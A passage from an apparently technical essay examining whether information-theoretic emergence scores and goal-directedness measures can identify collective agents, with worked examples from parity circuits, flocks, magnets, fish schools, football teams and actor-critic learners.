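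Hoel's later theory starts from two simpler notions. A cause c is sufficient for an effect e to the extent that e follows c, and necessary to the extent that e fails to occur without c:

$$\text{sufficiency} = P(e \mid c), \qquad \text{necessity} = 1 - P(e \mid \text{not } c).$$

A coarse description counts as emergent if it raises the two jointly, averaged over the system. Hoel also gives an information-theoretic version, determinism minus degeneracy. This equals effective information divided by log₂ n, where n is the number of states, and the division changes which descriptions count as emergent. For example, a system might have eight states in two classes of four, with each state leading at random to one of the four in its own class. Effective information is 1 bit for both the eight states and the two classes, so there is no emergence under the original theory. On the new measure, the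 value rises from 1/3 for the states to 1 for the classes.

The same thing happens in the parity example, where there was no gain under the original theory. Dividing the effective information by log₂ n gives 0.177 for the eight strings and 0.531 for the two parities, so the example now counts as a clear case of emergence. The three bits behave exactly as before, so the difference comes entirely from the change in the measure.

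Jansma and Hoel (2025), in *Engineering Emergence*, write that the new theory negates earlier mathematical criticisms, including Eberhardt and Lee's. They defend weighting states equally as equivalent to a randomized trial at each scale. To test a light switch, one compares "up" with "down" without counting the atoms in each position. They add that whether emergence exists no longer depends on this choice, because coarse descriptions can still raise determinism and lower degeneracy when states are weighted by their observed frequencies.

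That answers the complaint about weighting when the question is whether emergence exists, but not when it is how much. It does less to answer the other two complaints. An intervention on a macro-state is still an average over different micro-states. Hoel discards coarse descriptions whose dynamics don't match those of the fine description, which should at least reduce the problem with looking further ahead. Jansma and Hoel drop this check because, they say, it made no significant difference to their results, but they don't show the data.

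They also assume that every transition probability is known and that the recorded state leaves nothing out. Neither assumption is realistic for language-model agents. If each of ten agents had only ten possible guesses, there would be ten billion joint states to set. The guesses also leave out each agent's record of earlier rounds, which can influence what it does next. More practically, experimenters could overwrite a few guesses in randomly chosen rounds and check whether later totals change in response. This would not produce a full effective-information score, but it would test whether the group's state affects what happens next.

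### The analyst's choices

Even if that experiment showed that the group's state makes a difference, the size of the score would still depend on how the analyst set up the calculation. Rosas and colleagues write that emergence in their theory is always relative to a given division into parts, and in the parity example a different division can reduce the score to zero. The analyst also chooses the macro-variable. For the same panel, tracking whether most of the three lamps are lit, instead of their parity, would give only 0.029 bits.

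The score also depends on the time step. For parity, it is 0.531 bits one minute ahead, 0.320 two minutes ahead and 0.008 ten minutes ahead. A longer step can instead raise the score. If the circuit copied the parity from two minutes earlier, the score would be zero one minute ahead and one bit two minutes ahead.

Measures that separate synergy from redundancy also depend on the convention for redundancy. With the convention described earlier, a target that is 1 only when two bits are both 1 has 0.5 bits of synergy. Riedl and Rosas work through another convention, in which synergy is the most information a message can carry about the target without carrying any about either bit alone. The best such message is whether the bits match. If they differ, the target is certainly 0, and if they match, it is equally likely to be 0 or 1. The message reduces the uncertainty about the target from 0.811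 bits to an average of 0.5 bits, so the synergy is 0.311 bits.

Both conventions give some synergy in that example, but in others only one does. Suppose two programs in separate buildings each start with a random bit and repeat it forever. Each carries 1 bit about the pair's future, and together they carry 2. The first convention counts the smaller individual amount, 1 bit, as redundancy, which leaves 1 bit of synergy between programs that have never interacted. Another convention, called BROJA, gives neither redundancy nor synergy. Riedl and Rosas warn that the first convention can give redundancy between uncorrelated sources, and they recommend testing software on a case where the two conventions give different results.

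The practical criterion needs no such convention, but it also gives the two programs a high score. The parity of their bits never changes, and neither bit alone predicts it, so the score is 1 − 0 − 0 = 1 bit. (A positive score guarantees synergy only under conventions that meet certain conditions, and BROJA evidently doesn't meet them.) The score can therefore be as high as parity allows even when the parts are completely independent of each other, so a high score doesn't by itself show that the parts are statistically interdependent.

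A group's total can have the same problem. Suppose ten agents guess without any contact or feedback, and each one's guesses follow the same bell curve, with a correlation of 0.9 between one round and the next. The total carries 1.198 bits about its next value. Each guess carries only 0.061 bits about the next total, because the other nine guesses obscure its contribution, and the ten amounts add up to 0.609. The score is 1.198 − 0.609 = 0.589 bits, all of it due to the correlation between each agent's guesses and its own earlier ones.

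The meaning of a positive score therefore depends on the baseline it is compared with. Shuffling the order of the rounds destroys each agent's persistence along with any link between agents, so the score for these ten strangers would still look significant. A better baseline combines agents from different groups, which preserves each agent's habits but removes any interaction. Riedl and Rosas ask researchers to rule out persistence and shared cues before attributing a score to interaction. They report that the results of Riedl's guessing game held up in a test designed to account for persistence.

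In *Emergence and Algorithmic Information Dynamics of Systems and Observers*, Abrahão and Zenil (2021) study deterministic systems and measure information by the length of the shortest program that could produce an object. They prove that whether a system's behaviour counts as emergent depends on the observer's formal theory, although it is robust to the observer's programming language and to measurement errors. Some systems generate new information so fast that their behaviour counts as emergent under every theory, but only in the limit. The proofs don't cover random systems such as the parity example. If a similar result holds for those systems, any emergence found in a finite experiment would depend on the observer's theory.

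None of this makes the scores arbitrary. A city's population also depends on where its boundary is drawn, but once the boundary is fixed, the number is a fact about the city. Riedl and Rosas take a similar view. They concede that the theory doesn't supply the parts, the target, the time step or the redundancy measure, and that these choices limit what one can claim. They ask researchers to justify each choice, report at least one alternative, and add a redundancy measure from a different family that could give a different result. A score that holds up under these checks is a real property of the group under a reasonable description.

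### A ladder of evidence

Riedl and Rosas also rank claims about synergy by how much evidence supports them. From lowest to highest, the levels are detection, localization, causal identification, control and prediction. They illustrate the ranking with a study by Pedro Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues of attention heads, the components of language models that combine information from different parts of a text. The researchers detected synergy between pairs of heads and localized it in the models' middle layers. Switching off the synergistic heads damaged performance on complex tasks more than switching off redundant ones did, which is causal evidence. For control, the researchers trained the synergistic regions by reinforcement learning and got larger gains than from training redundant ones. For prediction, Riedl and Rosas offer only conjectures so far.

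For groups of agents, they place randomized instructions on the causal rung. Randomization gives good evidence that the instructions change the score, but not that the group's state causes what happens next, as the clerk's lamps show. If a coin toss decides whether he changes his note one time in ten or one time in two, the score will be 0.531 bits under the first instruction and zero under the second. The instruction causes the difference, and an experimenter could use it to control the score, but the parity of the lamps still has no effect on anything. To get evidence that the group's state has effects, the experimenter has to change that state directly.

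### Success and failure with the same score

A group could pass this test and still leave the scores silent about its goals. The formula for mutual information is

$$I(X;Y)=\sum_{x,y} p(x,y)\,\log_2\frac{p(x,y)}{p(x)\,p(y)}.$$

The formula for mutual information contains only probabilities, so renaming the states one to one reorders its terms without changing its value. The practical criterion for emergence adds and subtracts mutual information terms, so its value doesn't change either.

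Suppose three agents each vote yes or no in every round, and the group is on target when the number of yes votes is even. If the group is on target, it has a 0.05 probability of being off target in the next round. If it is off target, it has a 0.45 probability of being on target in the next round, so it is on target in nine rounds out of ten on average. All voting patterns with an even number of yes votes are equally likely, as are all those with an odd number. No single vote predicts whether the group will be on target in the next round, and the group's emergence score is 0.112 bits.

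Now take a second group that behaves in the same way, except that its first agent always casts the opposite vote. Every even count becomes odd and every odd count even, so the second group is on target only one round in ten. It leaves the target with probability 0.45 and returns with probability 0.05. Although this group usually fails where the first succeeds, its score is also 0.112 bits.

Using interventions instead of observations doesn't help, because effective information and its 2025 successor also depend only on how states lead to one another. This argument is therefore separate from the complaint about causation, since even a perfectly causal score would be the same for both groups.

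A defender could reply that the second group may also be an agent, one that aims to stay off target. The example doesn't rule that out, but it shows that we can't tell from the score which of two opposite aims a group has. The claim that a group is trying to succeed therefore needs other evidence about the group's aim.

Riedl and Rosas call a system's behaviour emergent only if it carries "synergistic information about task-relevant outcomes". This excludes a lot of irrelevant synergy. For example, ten agents might show a striking pattern in the combined length of their messages, but it wouldn't count if it had nothing to do with the task.

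The criterion specifies which outcomes matter, but not which are good. A team whose joint state reliably predicts failure has as much synergy about the outcome as one whose joint state predicts success. In Riedl's experiment, synergy alone didn't predict how well the groups performed.

The task comes from the analyst, not from observing the group, because the target is one of the choices that the theory leaves open. If someone hangs a sign reading "keep the number of lit lamps even" on the circuit's panel, the panel then has 0.531 bits of synergy about a task-relevant outcome, even though the sign has no effect on the circuit. A sign reading "keep the number of lit lamps odd" would give the same result.

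The same applies to the target number in the guessing game. The group's error is its total guess minus the target. Because the target is fixed within a game, subtracting it is another one-to-one renaming, so the total alone would get the same score, and an analyst could compute that score without knowing the target. (Sorting the errors into "too high" and "too low" would bring the target back in, but only as the point where the analyst divides the scale.) The target influences the agents through the feedback they receive, but the score doesn't measure whether they are getting closer to it.

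Riedl and Rosas propose a test for emergence, not for agency. The experimenter's task is the right standard for finding out whether a set of programs does something useful that its members can't do separately. Using this standard is also less arbitrary for language models than for lamps, because each model receives instructions about the task. But the instructions give the aim to the members, and the criterion doesn't test whether the group has it too.

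One could keep the experimenter's task out of the choice of macro-variable by having a program search for the variable. Riedl and Rosas mention recent work that does this by training a neural network to find a variable with a high score on the practical criterion. But the search still has no way to single out one value of the variable as the goal. Given the circuit's panel, it could find parity without any hint, yet it would have no basis for picking even over odd.

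## High scores without goals, and low scores in groups that act as one

A high emergence score is weaker evidence that a group is an agent if things without goals often score high too. Nobody has made a proper count of how often they do, but researchers have applied these and related measures to grids of cells, simulated flocks, magnets, fluids and stock markets, mostly for reasons unrelated to agency, and the results can serve as test cases. Some of these results are not emergence scores but measures of how much information passes to a part from the rest of the system, or of synergy about one chosen quantity, so we have to check each time what the researchers computed.

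### Particles and flocks

The Game of Life, devised by the mathematician John Conway, is a grid of cells that are each on or off. A cell that is on stays on only if two or three of its eight neighbours are on, and a cell that is off turns on only if exactly three are. These rules alone produce small patterns that hold together, which researchers call particles. Some of them, called gliders, travel across the grid.

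Rosas and colleagues built a particle collider on a grid of 225 cells. They set two particles facing each other, varied their types and positions from trial to trial, and ran the rule for 1,000 steps, until the grid had settled. The parts were the cells, and the macro-variable was a list of the types of particle present, regardless of position. The lists before and after the collision had a mutual information of 0.99. The practical criterion came to 0.58, so the individual cells' contributions added up to only 0.41. The earlier list also had a mutual information of at most 0.009 with the later state of any single cell, which is why Rosas and colleagues suggest that the particles may be causally decoupled from the cells, like the parity of the three bits.

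The grid as a whole has no goal for how the collision turns out, so this is a fairly clean case of a positive score without one. Whether a glider maintains itself is a separate question.

The set-up of the trials probably raised the score. Any one cell lay inside a given type of particle in some trials and outside it in others, so it provided little information about which types were present. If each type had always started in its own fixed place, one well-chosen cell could have been enough to identify the type, and the score would have fallen even though the rule was the same.

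The second test used a flocking model that Craig Reynolds published in 1987. Its simulated birds, called boids, follow three rules: fly towards the centre of the flock, line up with neighbours, and keep away from the nearest one. None of these rules gives the flock a destination. Rosas and colleagues simulated ten boids, took the flock's centre of mass as the macro-variable, and varied the strength of the avoidance rule. With no avoidance, the boids circle a slowly moving centre, and with a lot of it, they scatter. At intermediate strengths, flocks form and break up again, and the practical criterion was positive only in this range.

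Sas and colleagues reran the model at three settings of the avoidance rule. The middle setting, which produced the flock that looks alive, scored 0.63. At the highest setting, the ten boids mostly avoid each other and move in a way the paper describes as almost random, but they still scored 0.335, about half as much. Momentum may be part of the reason, since each boid's heading depends on its previous heading. The ten unconnected agents in the earlier example scored 0.589 bits only because each agent's guesses resembled its own earlier guesses.

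### Magnets

The Ising model is a simplified magnet made up of a grid of spins, each pointing up or down. Neighbouring spins tend to line up, but heat disrupts this alignment. Below a critical temperature (2.269 in the model's units) most spins point the same way, and above it they are disordered.

In 2013, Lionel Barnett and colleagues measured how much information passes from the whole grid to a single spin. Their measure was based on transfer entropy, which is how much knowing one thing's present state reduces uncertainty about another's next state, beyond what the other's own past already provides. According to *Anatomy of a Spin* (2015), they found that this flow peaks at a temperature of about 2.354, in the disordered phase above the critical temperature at which the magnet becomes ordered. *Rényi Information flow in the Ising model with single-spin dynamics* (2014) confirmed this using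 a different rule for flipping the spins, and also found that the flow between pairs of spins peaks at the critical temperature.

*Information Flow in First-Order Potts Model Phase Transition* (2018), a study of a related family of models, offers an explanation for the peak. Information flows only along the boundaries between clusters of matching spins. Inside a cluster, a spin's neighbours share its state, so knowing their states doesn't improve a prediction made from the spin's own past. As the magnet cools, each spin influences its neighbours more, but the clusters grow, leaving less boundary for that influence to cross. At very high temperatures there is plenty of boundary, but spins hardly influence each other. The total information flow is therefore greatest at an intermediate temperature.

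The flow of information from a whole to its parts is not an emergence score, because it includes what each neighbour carries on its own. Suppose a ring of bits starts at random and each bit copies the one to its left. The flow from the whole ring to any bit is then 1 bit, but the left-hand neighbour carries all of it, so the score for downward causation is zero. The Ising result shows only that a large and well-organized flow of this kind can occur in a model of a magnet.

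The same measure behaves differently in flocks. Brown, Bossomaier and Barnett (2018), in *Information flow in finite flocks*, simulated the Vicsek model, in which moving particles align with their neighbours, with some random noise. As they reduced the noise, the global flow did not peak near the transition to order and then fall, as in the magnet, but stayed level down to very low noise. An orderly flock therefore scores as high on this measure as one on the edge of disorder, whereas an orderly flock of boids scores much lower than a loose one on the practical criterion. The two studies used different flocking models, so the comparison isn't exact, but it would be risky to apply a conclusion from one measure to the other.

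### Fluids and markets

Turbulent flow is an obvious place to look for synergy because eddies of many sizes affect one another at once. *Information-theoretic causality and applications to turbulence* (2023) examines how energy passes from large eddies to small ones, and how the inner and outer layers of a flow interact. It divides causality into the same components as partial information decomposition. Martínez-Sánchez, Arranz and Lozano-Durán (2024) developed this approach into a method called SURD in *Decomposing causality into its synergistic, unique, and redundant components*. *Cause-and-effect approach to turbulence forecasting* (2025) uses SURD as the first step in a forecasting method. It describes SURD as dividing the uncertainty about a chosen future quantity into redundant, unique and synergistic contributions from the measured variables, plus a "causality leak" from unmeasured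 variables.

The leak contains only what the measured variables fail to predict, so it doesn't reveal a hidden cause that they happen to reflect, such as the clerk's note. If we apply the decomposition to his panel, with the next parity as the target, the uncertainty is 1 bit. The three lamps jointly predict 0.531 bits of it, which SURD counts as synergistic causality from the lamps, even though they cause none of it. The leak is the remaining 0.469 bits.

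Financial researchers have also moved from pairwise measures to synergy. Transfer entropy between stock indices shows which indices help to predict which others. *Synergistic Information Transfer in the Global System of Financial Markets* (Scagliarini, Faes and colleagues, 2020) uses partial information decomposition to analyse more than two indices at once.

In *An information-geometric formulation of distributed computation*, Liardi, Blackburne and Mediano (2026) define synergy as the distance between the observed probabilities and the closest model made by blending explanations that each use only one source. In the exclusive-or example, knowing either source alone leaves both values of the target equally likely. The closest model therefore also gives them equal probability, and the distance is the full 1 bit. When they applied their decomposition to financial markets, it found collective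 patterns that matched the market's sectors.

This result about markets may hold because companies in one sector face many of the same conditions. It gives no reason to think that the energy sector has goals, and the synergy doesn't show whether a whole market has consistent preferences. Liardi and colleagues apply the same method to chaotic equations and to the brain anatomy of more than a hundred mammal species. They describe the climate, the brain and the economy as engines of distributed computation.

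Synergy of this kind can also exist without emergence as Rosas and colleagues define it. Suppose the Tokyo and London indices predict tomorrow's New York index together, but neither does so alone. The two sources then have synergy. But if today's New York index already carries the same information, that information adds nothing to the system's emergence capacity, because a single part has it. Turning the market and turbulence measurements into emergence scores would require comparing how well the whole system predicts its own future with how well each part predicts it.

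### Comparing the living with the non-living

A direct way to test the scores would be to measure living and non-living collectives in the same way and see whether any score separates them. Being alive is not the same as being an agent, but a measure that separated bacteria from magnets would be a promising start. Kim, Valentini and colleagues (2021) propose a framework for this comparison in *Informational architecture across non-living and living collectives*. They think that life comes in degrees, and that the differences lie in how a system stores and processes information.

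Their best quantitative example is the cell cycle of fission yeast, modelled as a network of nine proteins that are each present or absent. About 74% of the network's 512 possible states lead to the one stable state that is biologically functional. The researchers added up the transfer entropy between every pair of proteins and did the same for two sets of random networks. One set matched the yeast network only in size, and the other also matched the number of activating and inhibiting links each protein had. The yeast network processed more information than most of the random networks in either set, and the flow was spread more evenly over its pairs. Holding four of the proteins fixed can steer the entire network into its functional state, and much of this distinctive pattern involved exchanges between those four and the other five.

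The random networks are a better control than most such studies have, because they are built from the same sort of parts but don't do the same job. But they are random wiring diagrams, so the study doesn't compare yeast with a magnet or a gas. The yeast processed more information in total than most of the random networks, but some of those networks, which have no biological function, processed at least as much.

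In another of their examples, the measure varied with how a group made its decision. A hundred simulated agents had to agree on the better of two sites. In some runs, each agent adopted the majority opinion among its neighbours, and in others it copied one neighbour at random. The majority rule was faster but less accurate. Each agent received more information when the group took longer to agree. Both kinds of group worked on the same problem, so the difference between them had to do with the decision rule and the time it took.

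Transfer entropy has also distinguished between two living collectives. When one ant leads another to a new nest site, the leader controls the pair's turning while the follower controls when they move and stop. In pairs of termites searching for a nest together, the leader controls both.

No measure in the review separates the living from the non-living. Kim and colleagues write that nobody had yet systematically compared the two, and that such a comparison might turn out to be impossible or meaningless. They also warn against relying on computer models for it, since the measures are sensitive to the rules the modeller chooses. They suggest using physical imitations such as oil droplets, which show some lifelike collective behaviour.

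### Perfect unison

Suppose that three parts always copy one another, so that all three are 1 or all three are 0, and that their shared state persists with probability 0.9. Take the shared state as the macro-variable. As with parity, its present value carries 0.531 bits about its next value. But now each part carries those same 0.531 bits, because anyone who sees one part knows the state of all three. The practical criterion gives

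$$\Psi = 0.531 - 3 \times 0.531 = -1.062 \text{ bits}.$$

With ten parts in unison, the score is −4.779 bits, and each additional part lowers it by 0.531 bits. The parity panel, in which any two lamps are statistically independent, scores +0.531 bits.

A negative score is normally inconclusive, but this group has no emergence. One part's present state contains all the information that the whole group's present state has about the group's future, so the parts have no synergy. The theorem of Rosas and colleagues then implies that no macro-variable of the group is emergent.

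We can also make the group less disciplined. With probability 0.9, the group's next state is the one most of its members are in now, and otherwise it is the opposite one. Each member then tries to adopt the new state but gets it wrong with some fixed probability. The macro-variable is the state the majority is in.

| Chance that a member gets it wrong | Information in the majority | Information in each member | Score |
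|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.531 | 0.531 | −1.062 |
| 0.1 | 0.464 | 0.298 | −0.43 |
| 0.4 | 0.041 | 0.011 | +0.008 |

The score rises as the members get worse at acting together. It becomes positive when they fail to do so four times in ten, and by then the group can barely hold a state from one step to the next.

The three parts can still act collectively if they are always the same, even though two of them then add nothing to prediction. Eight rowers who pull in perfect time move a boat that one of them couldn't, and three flight computers that agree can keep an aircraft flying after one fails. Sas and colleagues mention that redundancy protects biological systems against uncertainty, but the practical criterion only subtracts it.

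Real groups that move together can also score low. Sas and colleagues used published recordings of six schools of ten ayu, a Japanese river fish, and took each school's centre of mass as the macro-variable. They expected every school to score above zero, but the average was −0.01, because the fish moved so much alike that each one's path was a good predictor of the school's next position. In the flocking simulation, the boids with no avoidance, which circle together in a rigid mill, scored −1.39.

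Football teams are perhaps the best candidates for collective agents among the groups that researchers have scored. *Information-Theoretical Analysis of Team Dynamics in Football Matches* (Cheng, Chang and Doya, 2025) applied the practical criterion to the ten outfield players of each team in 34 matches of Japan's J-League. When the macro-variable was the team's centre of mass, the difference between the two teams' emergence scores in a half had a correlation of 0.74 with the difference in their possession. When it was the distance of that centre from the middle of the pitch, the correlation was 0.79. The scores reflect something about how the teams played, but if they measured whether a team is an agent, a team would tend to be less of an agent when the other side had more of the ball.

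The defenders' scores fit that reading especially poorly. In the minute before a shot, the defending side's score fell steadily on both of these macro-variables. Cheng and colleagues attribute this to growing redundancy as players synchronize to keep the defence stable, and they state that redundancy here does not imply a lack of collective behaviour. A defence synchronizing in this way is a good example of a group acting as one, yet its score falls as it does so. The result also depends on the macro-variable. With a measure of how closely the players were bunched together, the defenders' score rose during the second half of the same minute.

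The attackers' scores rose before a shot on both of the first two macro-variables, an apparent increase in coordination. For the centre of mass, very little of that rise had to do with shooting, since the slope was 0.0084 per second before shots and 0.0076 in minutes picked at random.

### What a defender can reply

A defender could say that the positive scores above are too small to matter, and that real agents would score much higher. Some evidence supports this. Rosas and colleagues also analysed recordings from 64 electrodes on the brains of macaques reaching for things. Their macro-variable, the wrist position predicted from the recordings, scored 1.275, about twice as much as the particles or the flock.

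But the scores aren't on a common scale. The wrist has three coordinates, tracked over 8 milliseconds, while the particle score spans 1,000 steps of a collision, and Cheng and colleagues warn against using their own scores to compare teams across different settings. One can also make a score as large as one likes by adding more systems. Suppose the macro-variable is the list of parities of ten circuit-driven panels, with 30 lamps in all. The list carries 10 × 0.531 = 5.31 bits about its next value and no single lamp carries any, so the score is the full 5.31 bits. It would be the same if the panels were in ten different cities, and a hundred panels would score 53.1 bits.

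Dividing by the largest possible score would remove this advantage of size, but a panel whose parity never slips would then get 100%.

The more technical reply is that the low scores come from overcounted redundancy. The correction by Sas and colleagues, which adds the redundancy back, makes a large difference:

| Group of ten | Practical criterion | After the first correction |
|---|---|---|
| Boids in a rigid mill | −1.39 | 0.66 |
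| Boids in a loose flock | 0.63 | 0.78 |
| Schooling fish | −0.01 | 0.98 |

With the full correction, the rigid mill scores higher than the loose flock. So this reply works for the fish, and anyone who wants to use a low score to rule out that a group is an agent should apply the correction first.

The correction can restore synergy that the criterion had hidden, but the three copying parts, which act in perfect unison, have none. The correction adds back twice their shared 0.531 bits, which raises their score from −1.062 to exactly zero, and further stages leave it there.

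The correction also raises scores that were already misleading. Sas and colleagues use the convention that can find redundancy between uncorrelated sources. For the ten agents who guess without any contact, this convention treats the 0.061 bits that each agent carries about the next total as shared among all ten. The correction adds nine times that amount, so their score rises from 0.589 to 1.137 bits, while three agents in perfect agreement score zero on the corrected measure.

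Measures of information flow also give unison a low score. The flow from the whole group to one of the copying parts is zero because the part's own past already provides all the information, as in the interior of a cluster of spins. Some measures do give unison a high score, such as total correlation, which is the sum of the parts' separate uncertainties minus their joint uncertainty. For the three copying parts, it is 3 − 1 = 2 bits. But ten radios tuned to the same station would also score high.

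The last reply is that the high scores are not mistakes. On a view like Levin's, where agency comes in degrees, a flock or a glider might have a little agency. The cases in this section would then not be counterexamples, because the score would be detecting agency that we had overlooked.

We can't rule out in general that a high-scoring group is a minimal agent, and the idea is more plausible for some cases than for others. But we trust a sensitive instrument because we can check its surprising readings by another method. If the only reason to call the flock a minimal agent is that it scores above zero, we haven't tested the score. The same reasoning would count the almost random boids, the ten strangers and the ten panels in different cities as agents, and it would deny agency to the parts in perfect unison, even though they are much better at holding a common state.

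Any other reasons to call the group an agent have to come from what it does. For the school of fish, we would want to know whether it heads for a particular place and finds another route when something blocks its path. Neither the score of −0.01 nor the score of 0.98 shows whether it does.

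## Goal-directedness as a further condition

If a school of fish swims around a net and then returns to its old heading, an observer has some reason to think it was going somewhere. Assuming a destination helps the observer predict what the school will do when something gets in its way. On one view of agency, a group is an agent if we can predict its behavior, including how it responds to interventions, by treating it as pursuing an aim.

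The view goes back to the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who thinks we can take three stances towards a system (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025, *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*). From the physical stance, we predict a thermostat from its metal and its currents. From the design stance, we predict it from what its makers built it to do. From the intentional stance, we treat it as if it believed that the room was cold and wanted it warmer. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) describes Dennett as holding that we are justified in ascribing beliefs and desires to a system when they are useful for predicting what it does. The system need not be a single body, so a company or a school of fish could qualify as easily as a person.

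"Useful" is too loose, because we can also describe a stone rolling downhill as wanting to reach the bottom. Two overlapping groups of AI researchers have defined the term more strictly.

### Adapting when the effects change

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines agents as systems that would adapt their policy (the rule by which they act) if their actions affected the world differently. The paper does not count a rock that happens to block a pipe as an agent, because the rock would not adapt if the pipe were wider. A profit-maximizing firm meets the definition, since it would change its price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price.

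Their main example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. The cheese is on the right nine times in ten. The floor is icy, so the mouse slips in the wrong direction one time in four. If it heads right, it gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7, and if it heads left, with probability 0.3. If the experimenter makes the ice so slippery that the mouse goes the wrong way three times in four, the mouse does better by heading left, and it will do so once it has had enough trials to learn about the ice.

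Two more checks help to identify the aim. The first is to give the mouse cheese wherever it ends up. The mouse then stops adjusting to the ice, which shows that its position was only a means to the cheese. The second is to remove every effect of the mouse's choice. An agent then has no reason to adapt, so anything that keeps adapting does so for some other reason.

Whether a system counts as an agent sometimes depends on how much of its history one includes. If someone replaces a heater with a cooler, the thermostat will still switch the cooler on when the room is cold, so by this definition the thermostat isn't an agent. But its designers would have built it differently had they known it would control a cooler, so the thermostat together with its design process is an agent. Kenton and colleagues treat programs trained by reinforcement learning in the same way, because the training process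 adapts but the finished program usually doesn't.

The panel with the circuit fails this test. Whatever its lamps are connected to, the circuit picks the next pattern by the same rule.

### How much an aim predicts

Kenton and colleagues' test gives a yes or a no, whereas MacDermott and colleagues measure by how much an aim improves prediction. Their mouse sees the cheese on its left or its right, with equal probability, and in one version goes to it eight times in ten. To score this mouse, they consider models of mice that pursue the cheese with every possible degree of success and are otherwise as random as possible. They take the model that best predicts the real mouse and compare it with blind guessing:

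$$\text{goal-directedness} = \max_{\text{models}}\ \mathbb{E}\left[\log_2 P_{\text{model}}(\text{action}) - \log_2 \frac{1}{\text{number of actions}}\right].$$

Under the best model, the mouse goes to the cheese with probability 0.8. The model's average log-probability is −0.722 bits, compared with −1 bit for guessing, so the mouse scores 0.278 bits. A mouse that always gets the cheese scores 1 bit. MacDermott and colleagues use natural logarithms, which give 0.19 and 0.69. The score is always zero for an outcome the system can't influence, however predictable that outcome is.

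We can apply this to the two groups of three voters described earlier. The first group produces an even number of yes votes in nine rounds out of ten, and the second in one round out of ten. Suppose an even number turns on a green light. Random voting would light it half the time. For the aim of keeping it lit, the first group scores 0.9 log₂(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 log₂(0.1/0.5) = 0.531 bits.

The second group also scores 0.531, because the measure counts systematic failure as no more accidental than systematic success. MacDermott and colleagues mention a signed version that makes the score negative when a system does worse than chance, which gives +0.531 for the first group and −0.531 for the second. The emergence score is 0.112 bits for both groups and has no such correction.

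They also tested the measure in a simulated grid of four rows and ten columns, where a program has to reach a goal square without being blown off a cliff. As they made the program's moves more random, its score fell towards zero. When they enlarged the goal from one square to as many as four, a perfect player's score also fell. Many policies reach a large goal, so reaching it is weaker evidence that the program was aiming for it. For the same reason, a group that hits an easy target gives little evidence that it was aiming for that target.

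The measure has a weakness that matters for groups. Any system that always does the same thing in the same situation gets the maximum score if its aim is defined as doing exactly what it does. MacDermott and colleagues therefore advise against choosing a system's own outputs as the target. In the circuit's panel, for example, the circuit scores zero for the aim "make the next parity even", because over the long run its parity is even only half the time. It scores 0.531 bits, the same as its emergence score, for the aim "keep whatever parity you have", which only restates the circuit's rule.

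The measure also cannot distinguish a group from its members. If ten mice in separate boxes each always find their own cheese, and the aim is defined as the total amount of cheese, the mice score 10 bits together even though they have never met.

### When one agent can stand in for many

In *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026) ask when a single-agent model of a group can replace a model containing many agents. In the main version of their theory, they define an agent as something that responds to every situation with a policy that maximizes the expected value of some utility function, which assigns a number to each outcome.

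The detailed model has variables for what each member does and for what follows from it. Each variable has a mechanism behind it, such as a member's policy or the odds that an action succeeds. The one-agent model has fewer variables, and two translations connect it to the detailed one. The first translates values, such as ten members' votes into a decision by the group. The second translates interventions, such as a change in ten members' preferences into a change in the group's preferences.

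The one-agent model is a valid abstraction if two routes always give the same answer. We can intervene on the detailed model, let its members respond, and translate the result. Or we can translate the intervention first and apply it to the one-agent model. In symbols,

$$P_{\text{many}}\big(\tau(V)\,;\,y\big) = P_{\text{one}}\big(V^*\,;\,\omega(y)\big),$$

where y is the intervention, τ translates values, ω translates interventions, and V and V* are the variables of the two models. The equation has to hold for every intervention that ω can translate, and also when nobody intervenes. In a strong abstraction, every possible intervention on the one-agent model also corresponds to at least one on the detailed model.

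This condition is much stricter than the one for a high emergence score. A score computed from observation requires only that the group's state helps predict its future in its actual circumstances, whereas the one-agent model must also correctly predict what the group would do in different circumstances.

#### The actor and the critic

Jørgensen and colleagues apply the theory to a common reinforcement learning design with two components. The critic estimates how much reward each action will bring, and it aims to be accurate. The actor chooses the action that the critic rates highest, and it aims for a high rating. Neither component aims for the reward itself, but the pair seems to pursue it.

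Suppose there are two actions and two states. Action 0 leads to state 1 with probability 0.1, and action 1 does so with probability 0.9. A reward follows with probability 0.2 in state 0 and 0.8 in state 1. An accurate critic rates action 0 at 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.26 and action 1 at 0.74, so the actor takes action 1. If the experimenter swaps the two states' reward probabilities, the ratings swap as well and the actor takes action 0. A single agent that wanted reward would make the same choices as the actor, both before and after the swap. Jørgensen and colleagues prove that this holds for every setting of the probabilities, so the one-agent model is a strong abstraction of the pair.

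The example matters for AI safety because an analysis of the two components can miss what they do together. Kenton and colleagues describe a plausible but mistaken diagram that shows only the critic as an agent, which would lead a reader to conclude that the system isn't trying to influence the state of the world. They suggested the one-agent picture as a remedy, and Jørgensen and colleagues supplied the proof. However, the pair is a single agent with respect to changes in the world but not every change inside itself, because the one-agent model leaves out the critic and so can't be used to predict what happens if someone tampers with the critic's ratings.

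#### Sharing an aim

Kenton and colleagues' procedure treats two agents with the same aim as one. In their example, a human and a robot share a utility function, and the procedure wrongly attributes all their decisions to a single decision-maker. Kenton and colleagues list this as a problem for future work.

Jørgensen and colleagues show that agents with identical aims don't always form a collective agent. In their example, two agents each choose 0 or 1. Each gets a payoff of 2 if both choose 1, a payoff of 1 if both choose 0, and nothing otherwise. If each expects the other to choose 0, each does best by choosing 0, so both keep choosing 0. A single agent making both choices would always choose 1 for both, so modelling the pair as one agent gives the wrong prediction.

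The conclusion changes if each agent assumes that the other will adapt to its choice. Both then choose 1, and the one-agent model is valid. So whether a group is an agent can depend on what its members want and how they reason about one another.

But the definition seems to count some groups as agents when it shouldn't. The ten mice in separate boxes respond to every change in the position of the cheese exactly as a single agent would if it controlled all ten and wanted as much cheese as possible. The one-agent model is therefore valid as long as the interventions only move cheese within boxes. To distinguish the mice from a single agent, an experimenter would have to create a trade-off, for instance by connecting the boxes so that one mouse could give up its piece of cheese to release two for the others. A single agent would make that sacrifice, but a mouse that cared only about its own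 cheese wouldn't. The test therefore needs interventions that put the group's interests in conflict with a member's.

### Ruling out a collective agent

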